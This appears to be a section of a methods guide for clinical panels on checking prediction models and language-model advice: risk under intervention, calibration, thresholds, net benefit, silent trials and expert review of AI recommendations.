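Risk under intervention is the probability that a patient would have an outcome if a specified action were taken, given what the clinic knows about her. Statisticians write it as E[Y(a)|X]. X is what the clinic knows, such as her age, diagnoses and blood pressure, and a is the action, such as taking a blood pressure drug for the next ten years. Y(a) is 1 if the outcome would happen under that action and 0 if it wouldn't. E means average and the bar means "given", so E[Y(a)|X] is the average of Y(a) over all patients with the same X. That average is a probability because Y(a) is always 1 or 0.

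Risk without treatment, E[Y(0)|X], is the case where the action a is "no treatment". Risk under past care is E[Y|X], which doesn't specify an action because Y is what happened to earlier patients under whatever care they got.

As an invented example of how far these can differ, suppose patients like this woman have a 12% risk without the drug and a 9% risk with it. If doctors used to treat half of them, and the treated and untreated were otherwise alike, a model of past care predicts a 10.5% risk. If doctors treated nine in ten, it predicts 9.3%, which is lower because more of the patients took the drug. A doctor who withholds the drug because 9.3% seems low leaves her with a 12% risk.

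This mistake nearly affected patients with pneumonia. Van Geloven and colleagues retell the case of a model meant to identify people whom doctors could safely treat at home. It predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals had given such patients intensive care and they had done well. Sending them home would have taken away the care that had lowered their risk. QRISK3, a British score for ten-year cardiovascular risk, has a milder form of the problem. Its developers did not account for people in the data who started statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, during the ten years. A person can therefore seem at low risk because similar people later took the drug that the doctor is considering.

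Adding treatment to the model as an input does not solve this. PREDICT, a New Zealand model built from more than 400,000 primary care records, gives one example patient an 11% five-year risk if she takes blood pressure drugs and 8% if she doesn't. The higher figure does not mean that the drugs are harmful. Doctors prescribe them to people who already have high blood pressure, and the model did not include earlier episodes of it, so taking the drugs is a sign that a patient has had high blood pressure in the past.

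Another common fix is to build the model only from untreated patients. This estimates risk without treatment correctly if two conditions hold. Among patients with the same X, who was treated must be unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment, and some patients with each value of X must have gone untreated. The first condition fails in the New Zealand data, and van Geloven and colleagues expect that using only the untreated patients would again give about 8%.

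Panels increasingly have to look for this fault in code that a language model wrote. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was given a description of a care-management problem, a list of variables and ten rows of data, and was asked for code for a prediction model. The data were a modified version of the synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues released. The right target was expected cost without the programme. Without a hint, the six older models never produced suitable code, and the five newest, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 3 of 150 answers (2%). In another 60 answers, the language model acknowledged the problem in its explanation but did not address it in the code.

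When the request explained in plain language how the programme affects outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, the newest models got it right 99% of the time. A panel's sentence contains much of that information, so it makes sense to include the sentence in the request. The error would have changed most predictions in this dataset only slightly, because under 1% of the records showed enrolment. It would matter far more for a drug that half the patients take. Cost was still the outcome, so even a correct answer would have kept the proxy from 2019.

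### Counting a drug's benefit twice

A developer can estimate risk under intervention by taking a drug's effect from randomised trials and fixing it in the model, instead of letting the model learn a misleading effect from routine records. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) describes versions of this approach for statins. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach works at a first visit but can go wrong at the second.

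The patient with a 12% risk might have a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) of 140. Trials show that the drug cuts risk by a quarter, so the model correctly predicts 9% on treatment. She takes the drug, her pressure falls to 130, and three months later the clinic runs the model again. The model reduces her risk by a fifth for the lower pressure, from 12% to 9.6%, and then by a quarter for the drug, to 7.2%. But the drug works mostly by lowering blood pressure, so the trial result already included that benefit and the model has counted it twice.

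The error could also lead her to stop treatment. At the second visit, the model estimates her risk without the drug at 9.6%. If the clinic treats people whose risk is above 10%, she now seems not to need the drug that lowered her blood pressure.

Sperrin and colleagues give a similar example with their own model. Jane is 65 and has type 2 diabetes and a systolic pressure of 140. Her predicted ten-year risk is 17.25% without treatment and 12.79% with it. After the drug lowers her pressure to 120, the same model gives 14.96% and 11.05%. Nothing else about her has changed, so both predictions should have stayed the same.

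They offer three remedies. The simplest, the Unexposed Mediator Model, keeps using the blood pressure measured before treatment. A mediator is something a treatment acts through, in this case blood pressure. In the invented case, the clinic keeps entering 140 and the model still gives 9%. Jane's figures stay at 17.54% and 13.01% on both visits. This suits a clinic considering one or two drugs, but it becomes unwieldy when many treatments affect many measurements.

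The Modifiable Risk Factor Model estimates a treatment's effect from the risk factors it changes. In the invented case, the fall to 130 lowers the risk from 12% to 9.6%, and the developer adds a small direct effect for whatever else the drug does, lowering the risk further to 9%. The researchers' version uses blood pressure, body mass index and cholesterol as the risk factors, so a doctor can compare drugs with diet. It estimates Jane's risk at 18.71% if she changes nothing, 14.05% if she takes a statin, 16.87% if a diet lowers her body mass index from 30 to 25, and 6.94% if she reaches healthy levels on all the risk factors.

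The Two-Component Model uses an ordinary prediction for the first visit and applies causal effects only to changes since then. It tends to be more accurate, but the clinic must keep the first visit's measurements for as long as it uses the model. That can be a nuisance when a patient moves to a practice with different software.

Sperrin and colleagues drew records of 2 million women and 2 million men from a database of UK general practices, then built the models on half the records and evaluated them on the other half. On average, the predicted and observed ten-year risks differed by about 0.1 percentage points for the Unexposed Mediator and Two-Component models, and by 0.5 points for the Modifiable Risk Factor Model, which was off by 1.4 points or more for a tenth of people. These small averages make all the models look somewhat more accurate than they are, because half the people were younger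 than about 35 and had very low risk, which left little room for error.

This test cannot show that the treatment effects are right. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, so the researchers calculated those outcomes using the same effects they had built into the models. When they tried a method that avoids this circularity, the Two-Component Model looked miscalibrated (its predicted risks did not match the observed frequencies). That result is also hard to interpret, because the method relied heavily on a small fraction of the patients and estimated some treatment effects in the wrong direction.

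The predictions therefore depend on assumptions that a panel should read before it accepts them:

- The trial effects apply to the clinic's own patients, including those too old or too ill to have joined a trial.
- The developer has included every important way in which a treatment affects the outcome.
- A fall of 10 points in blood pressure has the same benefit whether it comes from a tablet or from exercise.
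- Blood pressure would have stayed the same without treatment.

The last assumption is doubtful over ten years, because blood pressure tends to rise with age. The first visit is also an arbitrary starting point, as the researchers admit. Still, a model with stated assumptions seems better than one whose predictions imply that a patient no longer needs her drug because it has worked.

### High risk and high benefit

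Even if a clinic correctly estimates each patient's risk without treatment, it may not know whom to treat first. Suppose treatment lowers one patient's risk from 20% to 19% and another's from 10% to 6%. Treating 100 patients like the first prevents one bad outcome, and treating 100 like the second prevents four, so a clinic that ranks patients by their risk without treatment would start with the group that benefits less.

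This happens in follow-up care when a phone call can't help the patients most likely to return to hospital. A patient with advanced cancer may top a readmission list, while a call could help someone lower down who misunderstood how to take her new tablets.

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked for this mismatch in five randomised trials. Two tested medical treatments, liquorice for sore throats after surgery and acupuncture for chronic headache. The others tested cash grants, job training and smaller school classes. In four of the five, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain and benefit varied widely among people with the same risk. Choosing people by risk tended to do better than choosing them at random, though the difference was never clear.

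Ranking people by predicted benefit clearly did better than ranking them by risk only in the trial of class sizes. The researchers then simulated a much better predictor of benefit by giving it people's actual outcomes, which no clinic could do. With that predictor, ranking by benefit did better than ranking by risk in every trial. The idea is therefore sound, but most trials collect too little data to use it.

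Sharma and Wilder suggest that large sets of routine records might fill the gap even if they are somewhat biased, because ranking by benefit usually still did better after they added bias to their simulation. That seems optimistic for drug treatment, since bias in the New Zealand data made blood pressure drugs look harmful. A ranking based on those data could put the people who need the drugs last.

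Ranking patients by risk is reasonable when a treatment cuts everyone's risk by about the same proportion. If a drug removes a quarter of the risk, a 20% risk falls by five percentage points and a 10% risk by two and a half, so ranking by risk gives the same order as ranking by benefit. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) adds that ranking by risk can also be competitive with ranking by estimated benefit when there are too few patients to estimate individual effects well, which will be true of most single clinics. Ranking by risk suits the heart-check score fairly well, because a diagnosis would have given everyone invited in the British study a reason to consider anticoagulants.

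A clinic may also rank patients by risk for ethical reasons. It may think the sickest patients should be helped first, even if the same effort would prevent more illness among others. In Sharma and Wilder's trials, when benefit was predictable, ranking by risk was generally the better choice only if a gain to someone at fairly high risk counted for at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at fairly low risk. Some panels may accept that weighting, but they should be aware that they are doing so.

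Most clinics will have no benefit estimates, but for each of the 20 patients at the top of the list, they can ask the nurse who would phone the patient what a call could change.

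## Checking a risk prediction on local data

Once a panel has agreed on what a score should predict and who will act on it, the panel can test the score on its own patients. It usually does this by running the score on old records, using only what was known on a date at least a year ago, and then counting what happened to the patients. The panel first checks discrimination, which is how well the score ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who won't. It then checks calibration, which is how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. Finally, it chooses a threshold and calculates the net benefit of acting on it. Discrimination comes first because a statistician can often correct poor calibration quickly, while poor discrimination usually calls for a different model.

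In an invented example, a network of clinics has 10,000 patients, 500 of whom will have an emergency hospital admission within a year. A score estimates each patient's risk, and nurses would offer a programme of visits to those at high risk.

### Reading the published study first

Before anyone runs the score, the panel should read whatever the developer has published. Two checklists help. One is the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) wrote for researchers and which lists what a paper on a prediction model should report. The panel can use it to check whether a paper gives enough information to judge the model, such as where the patients came from, how many had the outcome and how the researchers handled missing data.

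PROBAST+AI leads a reader to ask whether the work was sound. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, give 16 questions about how a team built a model and 18 about how it tested the model. They cover the patients, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. A panel that is short of time could start with these, put here in plain words:

- Do the patients in the study represent the people the model is for?
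- Would every predictor be available at the moment of use?
- Did the people who recorded the outcome do so without knowing the predictors?
- Did the researchers test the model on data they had not used to build it?
- Did they check calibration and net benefit as well as discrimination?

A clinician can answer the questions about predictors and outcomes, and a statistician can answer those about analysis. In the part on testing, a "no" or "probably no" points to a high risk of bias, meaning the study may make the model look better or worse than it is.

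Models for primary care have done badly on these questions. Hunik, Chaabouni and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care*, used the earlier version of PROBAST to assess 15 papers on AI models built from primary care records. Nine had a high risk of bias, for reasons including small samples and predictors that were also part of the outcome's definition. The risk in the other six was unclear because the papers left out information such as how the researchers handled missing data. Only two of the 15 tested a model in a primary care setting. Chalati, Shirvankar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Machine Learning methods effective in detecting undiagnosed atrial fibrillation*, reviewed 16 studies and rated eight at high risk of bias. Four of the 16 tested their model on patients from elsewhere.

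The searches for both reviews ended in 2023, so they miss the newest models. A model with a high risk of bias may still be good, but its published results are weak evidence that it is.

### Whether the score ranks patients correctly

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC. The invented network has 500 × 9,500 = 4.75 million pairs of one patient who will be admitted and one who won't. If the AUC is 0.78, the patient who will be admitted has the higher score in about 3.7 million of those pairs.

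No particular AUC makes a model good enough to use. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares 32 performance measures and explains that the AUC ignores the consequences of mistakes. The AUC also depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. If a programming error divided every predicted risk by 100, the AUC would stay the same, but no patient would reach the threshold for help.

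The AUC a developer reports may not hold on local data. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* collects tests of a readmission model from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic records. The AUC was 0.76 at one Duke University hospital and 0.72 at two others. Among 467 Duke outpatients getting antibiotics through a drip, it was 0.51, about the same as chance. A clinic that follows up such patients would have learned little from the hospital-wide figures.

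A model's good AUC can also depend largely on a single diagnosis category. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* found this in one hospital's model, where the category was stays labelled as planned admissions or discharges. Discrimination fell substantially when the researchers left it out. They also had to correct the outcome, because an earlier readmission rate of 9.7% covered only days 15 to 30 after discharge. The rate for the full 30 days was about one in five. A discharge nurse might well have noticed that 9.7% was implausibly low.

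The clinician and the nurse should therefore also read some records. They could reasonably start with those of twenty patients with the highest scores and twenty who were admitted despite low scores.

### Whether a 10% risk means 10%

If the invented score is well calibrated, its 10,000 predicted risks add up to about 500. The simplest check is to divide the number of patients who had the outcome by that sum. Van Calster and colleagues apply this check to ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, ADNEX ranked tumours very well, with an AUC of 0.91, but the ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. A surgeon who relied on the percentages would have underestimated the chance of cancer for most of the women.

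The total can be right while the individual risks are wrong, for example if the score is too high for frail patients and too low for everyone else. The panel should therefore ask for a calibration plot, which compares predicted and observed risk from the lowest predictions to the highest. In the example, the 800 patients with the highest scores have an average predicted risk of 20%, so about 160 of them should be admitted if the predictions are accurate. Instead of the plot, a vendor may offer a statistical test that found "no significant miscalibration". Van Calster and colleagues advise against relying on these tests, because a bad model can pass if the sample is small, and even a trivial error can make a good model fail if the sample is very large.

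A clinician may be able to explain the statistician's plot when the statistician cannot. For example, if predictions run too high at one practice, its doctors may know that the heart failure clinic they opened last year now prevents some admissions. The statistician can then recalibrate the score, which means adjusting the predicted risks to match local frequencies. Recalibrating ADNEX brought its plot closer to the ideal line, but it did not change how the model ranked patients by risk, so it could not improve discrimination.

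Calibration needs its own check because it can go wrong while the AUC stays the same, as *Validation is not enough* found in two systems soon after launch. Even a well-calibrated prediction of risk under past care doesn't estimate the risk without treatment.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the panel considers offering the nurse visits to everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more. The score then divides the 10,000 patients as follows.

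| | Will be admitted | Will not be admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 7,800 | 8,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flags, here 300 of 500, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the score does not flag, here 7,800 of 9,500, or 82%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who will have the outcome, here 300 of 2,000, or 15%. A nurse on the phone with a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, because she doesn't yet know whether that patient will be admitted.

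The percentage of patients classified correctly, often called accuracy, is a poor measure of how useful a risk score is. The score classifies 8,100 of the 10,000 patients correctly, or 81%. A rule that calls everybody low risk gets 9,500 right, or 95%, but misses all 500 patients the score is meant to find.

A threshold reflects how many false alarms people will accept for each patient correctly flagged. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so the panel accepts up to nine unneeded offers for each needed one. If the nurse visits prevent a quarter of admissions, 40 people whose risk is exactly 10% must have the visits to prevent one admission, because four of them would otherwise be admitted and the visits prevent one of those four admissions.

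| Threshold | False positives accepted per true positive | People treated at exactly this risk to prevent one event |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 80 |
| 10% | 9 | 40 |
| 20% | 4 | 20 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 10 |

No calculation can show whether one avoided admission is worth 40 courses of nurse visits or only 20. The answer depends on how bad an admission is, how tiresome the visits are and what else the nurses could be doing, and reasonable people weigh these differently. When researchers asked clinicians in several countries what risk of cancer would justify more extensive ovarian surgery, their responses supported thresholds from 5% to 40%.

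The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged patient. *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments* describes a model that flags patients, about one in four of whom have a recorded history of self-harm. If a flag prompts the doctor to ask one more question, which takes about 30 seconds, three false alarms for each correct flag seem tolerable, though the question can intrude on a patient's privacy. If every flag led to a formal psychiatric consultation, the same false alarms could use up much of the consultation service's capacity.

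The whole panel should therefore choose the threshold, and the person who signs off the system should approve it. The statistician should show the panel what each choice would lead to. Patients can describe what a false alarm is like, nurses can say how long the work takes, and doctors can say how much harm a missed case does. In their private ratings, panel members could each state how many needless courses of visits they would accept to prevent one admission. Some software picks the threshold that gives the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This is also a value judgement, because it treats the two as equally important. Van Calster and colleagues say that is almost never right in medicine.

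An alert threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the updated Epic Sepsis Model at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed to send alerts at a score of 14 and another at 37. The health system with the highest AUC, 0.92, had a positive predictive value of 20%, while one with an AUC of 0.85 had a value of 26% because sepsis was more common among its patients. The study covered emergency and hospital care with live alerts, but thresholds and predictive values can vary like this wherever patients differ.

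### Weighing the mistakes with net benefit

Net benefit puts the correct and mistaken flags on one scale. It takes the number of true positives, subtracts the false positives weighted by the odds of the threshold, and divides by the number of patients:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / patients

where t is the threshold. For the invented score at 10%, this is (300 − 1,700 × 0.1/0.9)/10,000 = 0.011. Acting on the score is therefore worth as much as correctly flagging 111 of the 10,000 patients with no false alarms at all.

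To interpret this figure, the panel needs to compare it with the alternatives. Offering visits to everyone has a net benefit of (500 − 9,500 × 0.1/0.9)/10,000 = −0.056, which is worse than the 0 from offering them to no one. The panel should also compare the score with a simple rule. If the clinics now phone their 2,000 oldest patients and 200 of those will be admitted, that rule has a net benefit of (200 − 1,800 × 0.1/0.9)/10,000 = 0, so the score is clearly better.

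The result depends on the panel's values. A member who would accept at most four false alarms for each correct flag, which is a 20% threshold, calculates 300 − 1,700/4 = −125 for the same list. She considers it worse than having no list and wants a shorter one. When members differ like this, a statistician can draw a decision curve, which shows the net benefit at every threshold that someone on the panel finds reasonable. If the score beats the alternatives across that whole range, the panel can approve it before settling on a threshold.

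### When the nurses can see only 800 patients

Net benefit is calculated as if everyone above the threshold gets the offer. At a 10% threshold, the invented network would need to see 2,000 patients, but its nurses have time for only 800.

If the network offers visits to the 800 patients with the highest scores, 160 of them would be admitted without the visits. Half of the 800 accept. If they have the same average risk as those who decline, 80 of them would be admitted without the visits. The visits prevent a quarter of these admissions, which is 20 of the network's 500.

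This number is low for a score with a fairly good AUC, and the panel can use the same arithmetic to see what would raise it.

| Change | Admissions prevented |
|---|---|
| Nurses see 800 patients picked at random | 5 |
| Nurses see 800 of the 2,000 flagged patients in no particular order | 15 |
| Nurses see the 800 with the highest scores | 20 |
| The same, but three-quarters accept instead of half | 30 |
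| Nurses see all 2,000 flagged patients and half accept | 37.5 |

Working from the top of the list instead of alphabetically costs nothing and prevents five more admissions. Persuading more people to accept prevents another ten. To prevent ten more with a better model instead, the developer would have to find 240 future admissions in the top 800 rather than 160, which would be very hard. A care coordinator who knows why patients refuse may therefore help the programme more than another year of modelling.

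Seeing the other 1,200 flagged patients would prevent 17.5 more admissions, or one for about every 69 appointments, compared with one for every 40 among the first 800. Managers can weigh this against the cost of hiring nurses. If they decide not to hire, the clinic is in effect using a higher threshold than the panel chose, and it should record that staffing was the reason. Otherwise people may later mistake the higher threshold for a medical judgement that patients below it don't need help.

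Some teams instead start from how many alarms their staff can handle. In *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms*, the oncologists initially chose to allow alarms at 10% of treatment sessions, which they felt would find high-risk patients without exhausting the staff. This is practical, but the panel should still work out what level of risk the limit corresponds to and whether it leaves out people who everyone agrees should get help.

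### Checking subgroups

A score that works on average may fail for some groups of patients, so the panel should repeat the checks by age, sex, ethnicity, language and clinic. The patient and the ethicist can help choose the groups before anyone sees the results, which stops people from trying different groups until they find a difference or choosing groups that hide one.

Small numbers usually make it hard to check a score within a subgroup. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 patients need an interpreter and 30 of them will be admitted. If the score flags 15 of the 30, its sensitivity is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 67%. The score might work better for these patients than for the rest, or it might miss two-thirds of those who will be admitted. Even large studies have this problem. One health system in Wong and colleagues' study had 103,818 hospital encounters but only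 30 sepsis cases in Asian patients.

A finding of "no significant difference" in such a group is therefore little reassurance. The panel can add earlier years or pool results with nearby clinics, and someone can read the records of the 15 patients the score missed. If 12 of them had no recorded diagnoses because they rarely see a doctor, the panel has found a likely reason for most of the misses, which the confidence interval could not provide.

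People often want a score to be equally well calibrated in every group and to have the same error rates in each. When groups differ in risk, a score generally can't meet both goals, however many patients there are. Suppose, for example, that the invented score gives only two predictions, 15% for flagged patients and 2.5% for everyone else, and that both are correct in group A and in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
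|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged, at 15% risk | 1,600 | 400 |
| Flagged and admitted | 240 | 60 |
| Not flagged, at 2.5% risk | 3,400 | 4,600 |
| Not flagged but admitted | 85 | 115 |
| All admissions | 325 (6.5%) | 175 (3.5%) |
| Sensitivity | 74% | 34% |
| Share of patients without an admission who are flagged | 29% | 7% |

In both groups, 15% of patients with a predicted risk of 15% are admitted, and the clinic treats patients with the same score alike. But the score identifies 74% of future admissions in group A and only 34% in group B, because more of group B's admissions are among patients with low predicted risk. Group A is disadvantaged in a different way, since its false alarm rate is four times as high as group B's.

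The conflict follows from how the measures are related. If p is a group's risk, v the positive predictive value and s the sensitivity, then the share of patients without the outcome who get flagged must equal s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v. If two groups have the same v and s, that share must differ between them unless their risks are equal or prediction is perfect. The clinic could flag more of group B's admissions by lowering that group's threshold, but it would then offer visits to people in group B at 2.5% risk while refusing people in group A at the same risk.

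For offers of preventive help, calibration within each group and a single threshold seem the better default, because people with the same chance of benefit then get the same offer. This default fails when group B's risk looks lower only because its members have trouble getting to hospital, which is the proxy problem again. The panel can also help group B without using the score, such as by letting nurses add patients to the list.

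### Running the score silently

Old records can't show whether the score will work on today's data feed. In a silent trial, the score runs on live patient data while its output stays hidden from the people giving care. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in how AI reaches patients, and discuss silent trials in relation to this gap.

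Live systems often have less data than research models. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a model that predicted death after surgery had an AUC of 0.925 with 58 inputs. The version the hospital connected to its live records had 32 inputs and an AUC of 0.874, which was still better than the grade anaesthetists routinely give patients (0.814). An engineer on the panel would look for such losses and for results that arrive too late for the score to use. The nurse or care coordinator would watch the number of flags per day, which determines whether the staffing plan is realistic.

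In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) show how a silent run can be used to set a threshold. Seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester had software that looks for 124 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, and had to decide which of these should move an X-ray up the reading queue. The researchers ran the software silently on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors. They also ran it on X-rays from 1,282 earlier patients with confirmed lung cancer, then compared three settings.

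| Findings that give an X-ray priority | Known cancers caught | Family doctors' X-rays given priority |
|---|---|---|
| 18 with a strong statistical link to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 chosen by clinicians who had seen the figures | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| All 41 candidates | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The researchers estimate that moving from 18 findings to 32 would catch about seven more cancers among the 13,802 X-rays. It would also give priority to about 1,490 more people without cancer, or about 210 for each extra cancer. They estimate that moving from 32 to 41 would catch about two more cancers, but give priority to over 1,100 more people without cancer for each one. The clinicians' choice of the middle setting looks sensible, especially since someone still reads the other X-rays later.

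The cancer figures are less certain than the workload figures. The silent run was too short to find out who had cancer, so the researchers assumed that 1% of the patients had a cancer visible on the X-ray. The earlier patients all had an X-ray on which a radiologist had reported something abnormal, so that group excludes patients whose cancers radiologists missed. Two of the researchers worked for the companies that supply the software and the platform, and no patients helped design the study.

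The right length for a silent run depends on how many outcomes the panel needs to see. Estimating a sensitivity of around 60% to within ten percentage points either way requires about 90 patients with the outcome. A hospital with 500 discharges a month and a 12% readmission rate has 60 readmissions a month, so two months of scores are enough, followed by a month of waiting for the last patients' outcomes. For a group that makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients, the same precision would take about 15 months.

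A silent run of reasonable length is too short to check predictions of distant outcomes. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes how Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, silently scores its cardiology outpatients each morning for their risk of death or unplanned admission within two years. Nobody can fully check a morning's predictions until those two years have passed. A panel evaluating a score like this can judge its accuracy on old records and use a few weeks of silent running to check the data feed and the workload.

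Systems that produce written output can also be run silently, but people then have to read the output. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system of language models that searches cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy and grades their severity. They measured performance by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is 1 for a perfect system. For current side effects, F1 was 0.92 on 263 older notes and 0.72 on 884 new notes during three months of silent running. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later one also covers judgements about cause and certainty. Still, the system's severity grades fully matched human review in only 62% of the new notes. The researchers attributed the decline in performance to changes in how doctors wrote notes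 and in the mix of patients.

For recommendations, a silent run can also show how often the system would interrupt a clinician, how long each comment takes to appear and whether the system reads the right patient's note. Ko (2026) similarly distinguishes the two kinds of output. The controls listed for predictive AI include calibration, thresholds and alert burden, while those for generative AI include traceable sources and human verification.

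Before any silent run, the panel should decide what happens if someone checking the hidden output sees that a patient is in danger. Few doctors would consider protecting the test a good enough reason to keep quiet. A named clinician could review the most alarming outputs each day, with permission to contact the patient's team, and the statistician could record each contact.

Silent running can't show what people will do with the output, because they never see it. The Greater Manchester figures don't show whether radiologists would keep up with the priority queue, whether they would read an X-ray less carefully if the software left it in the ordinary queue, or whether anyone with lung cancer would start treatment sooner.

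## Checking recommendations written by language models

Suppose a language model comments on a clinical note about a 58-year-old woman with diabetes, reduced kidney function and a cough: "Likely viral infection. Advise rest and fluids. Repeat the blood pressure, which was 158/96, within two weeks." A clinician has to read this comment to check it because, unlike a risk score, it gives no probability to compare with outcomes.

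A model's wording, and sometimes its advice, can also change between runs or when the note changes slightly. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of changing the note, using 100 cases based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. For each case, specialists picked ten changes that should not have affected the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on the changed cases.

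The advice can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. If the comment on the woman's cough had stopped at "fluids", every word might still have been true, but nobody would have rechecked her blood pressure. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, though the marking was strict, and an action that the answer only implied often counted as missing.

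### Setting up the review

The cases should come from the clinic's own records. A random sample shows how often the advice is bad, but it may contain few of the worst errors. If one recommendation in 200 could cause severe harm, a random sample of 300 will contain none 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). The panel should therefore add cases where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as pregnant patients, people on anticoagulants and people with an abnormal result that nobody followed up. It should report their results separately, because including them would distort the estimate of the everyday error rate. It should also run some cases several times to see whether the advice changes.

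Reviewers then need a rubric, a fixed set of questions to answer about every recommendation. The examples below are invented comments on the woman with the cough.

| Criterion | Question for the reviewer | A comment that does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Is every statement true of this patient and in line with the guideline? | Calls her blood pressure normal |
| Complete | Is anything missing that she needs? | Deals with the cough and leaves out the blood pressure |
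| Feasible locally | Can this clinic and this patient do it? | Asks for a 24-hour blood pressure monitor that the clinic doesn't own |
| Severity of possible harm | How bad could the result be if the officer followed the comment as written? | Suggests ibuprofen for her aches, which could damage her kidneys further |

Completeness is the hardest criterion to rate, because a fluent comment looks complete. It helps to list what the advice must contain before anyone reads it. Wu and colleagues listed 4,249 possible actions for their 100 cases, and three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, a 1 meant that carrying it out could cause severe harm, and 4 to 6 meant that the balance was uncertain. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. A clinic can't produce lists that long, but a doctor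 can probably write down the four or five essential actions for a case in a few minutes.

Reviewers should not know which product wrote the advice or what later happened to the patient, since a bad outcome makes earlier advice look worse. Mixing in some advice written by doctors can also show how the AI compares with what patients get now.

A second reviewer should rate some of the cases without seeing the first reviewer's ratings. Where the two disagree, a third reviewer can decide. The panel should still keep the original ratings, because agreement measured after disagreements are resolved would be far too high.

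### The expert safety review of AI Consult

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. They studied an early version of AI Consult, in which clinical officers pressed a button to get advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a later randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues tested a version that comments automatically.

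The researchers took a random sample, balanced by age group, of consultations at 16 clinics between July and September 2024. Penda chose 30 licensed doctors from 162 applicants to review them. The doctors attended a half-day workshop and scored 30 practice records that four of the researchers had already scored. All the doctors passed. They then reviewed 1,469 consultations, judging the advice mainly against guidelines approved by Kenya's Ministry of Health. A random 10% of the consultations went to a second reviewer who did not see the first reviewer's scores.

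| Finding | Encounters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advice fully or mostly in line with local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% |
| Invented or clinically inaccurate content | 50 | 3.4% |
| Potentially harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| Potentially harmful recommendation of major concern | 37 | 2.5% |
| Harmful advice fully or partly reflected in the officer's final note | 67 | 4.6% |
| Risk in the officer's first note fully or partly removed after the advice | 118 | 8.0% |

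The 95% confidence interval for the rate of potentially harmful advice is 6.5% to 9.3%. The most common problems were an unsuitable medicine (54 cases) and failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis (37 cases). The model also invented content, for example by expanding "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude.

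Advice counted towards the 99% that followed the guidelines even if it only "mostly" followed them, so a comment with one bad drug in an otherwise standard plan could also be among the 7.8% that were potentially harmful. A panel that asked only about guidelines would have missed most of the potentially harmful advice.

The officers' own first notes had a safety concern in 547 encounters (37%), so good advice could have improved many of them. The researchers calculate that officers acted on 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because most of the cases of major concern that the researchers audited were omissions, such as advice that endorsed a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. If that treatment stays in the final note, the officer can appear to have followed harmful advice despite changing nothing.

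The harm rate is also uncertain, because most records had only one reviewer. A single doctor raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, and the audit found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement rather than clear errors. About 147 records, a tenth of the total, had a second reviewer. At the overall rate, only 11 or 12 of these would contain harmful advice, which is too few to learn whether doctors agree about harm. A panel could learn much more with the same effort by sending every recommendation rated harmful to a second reviewer, mixed in with a random share of the others.

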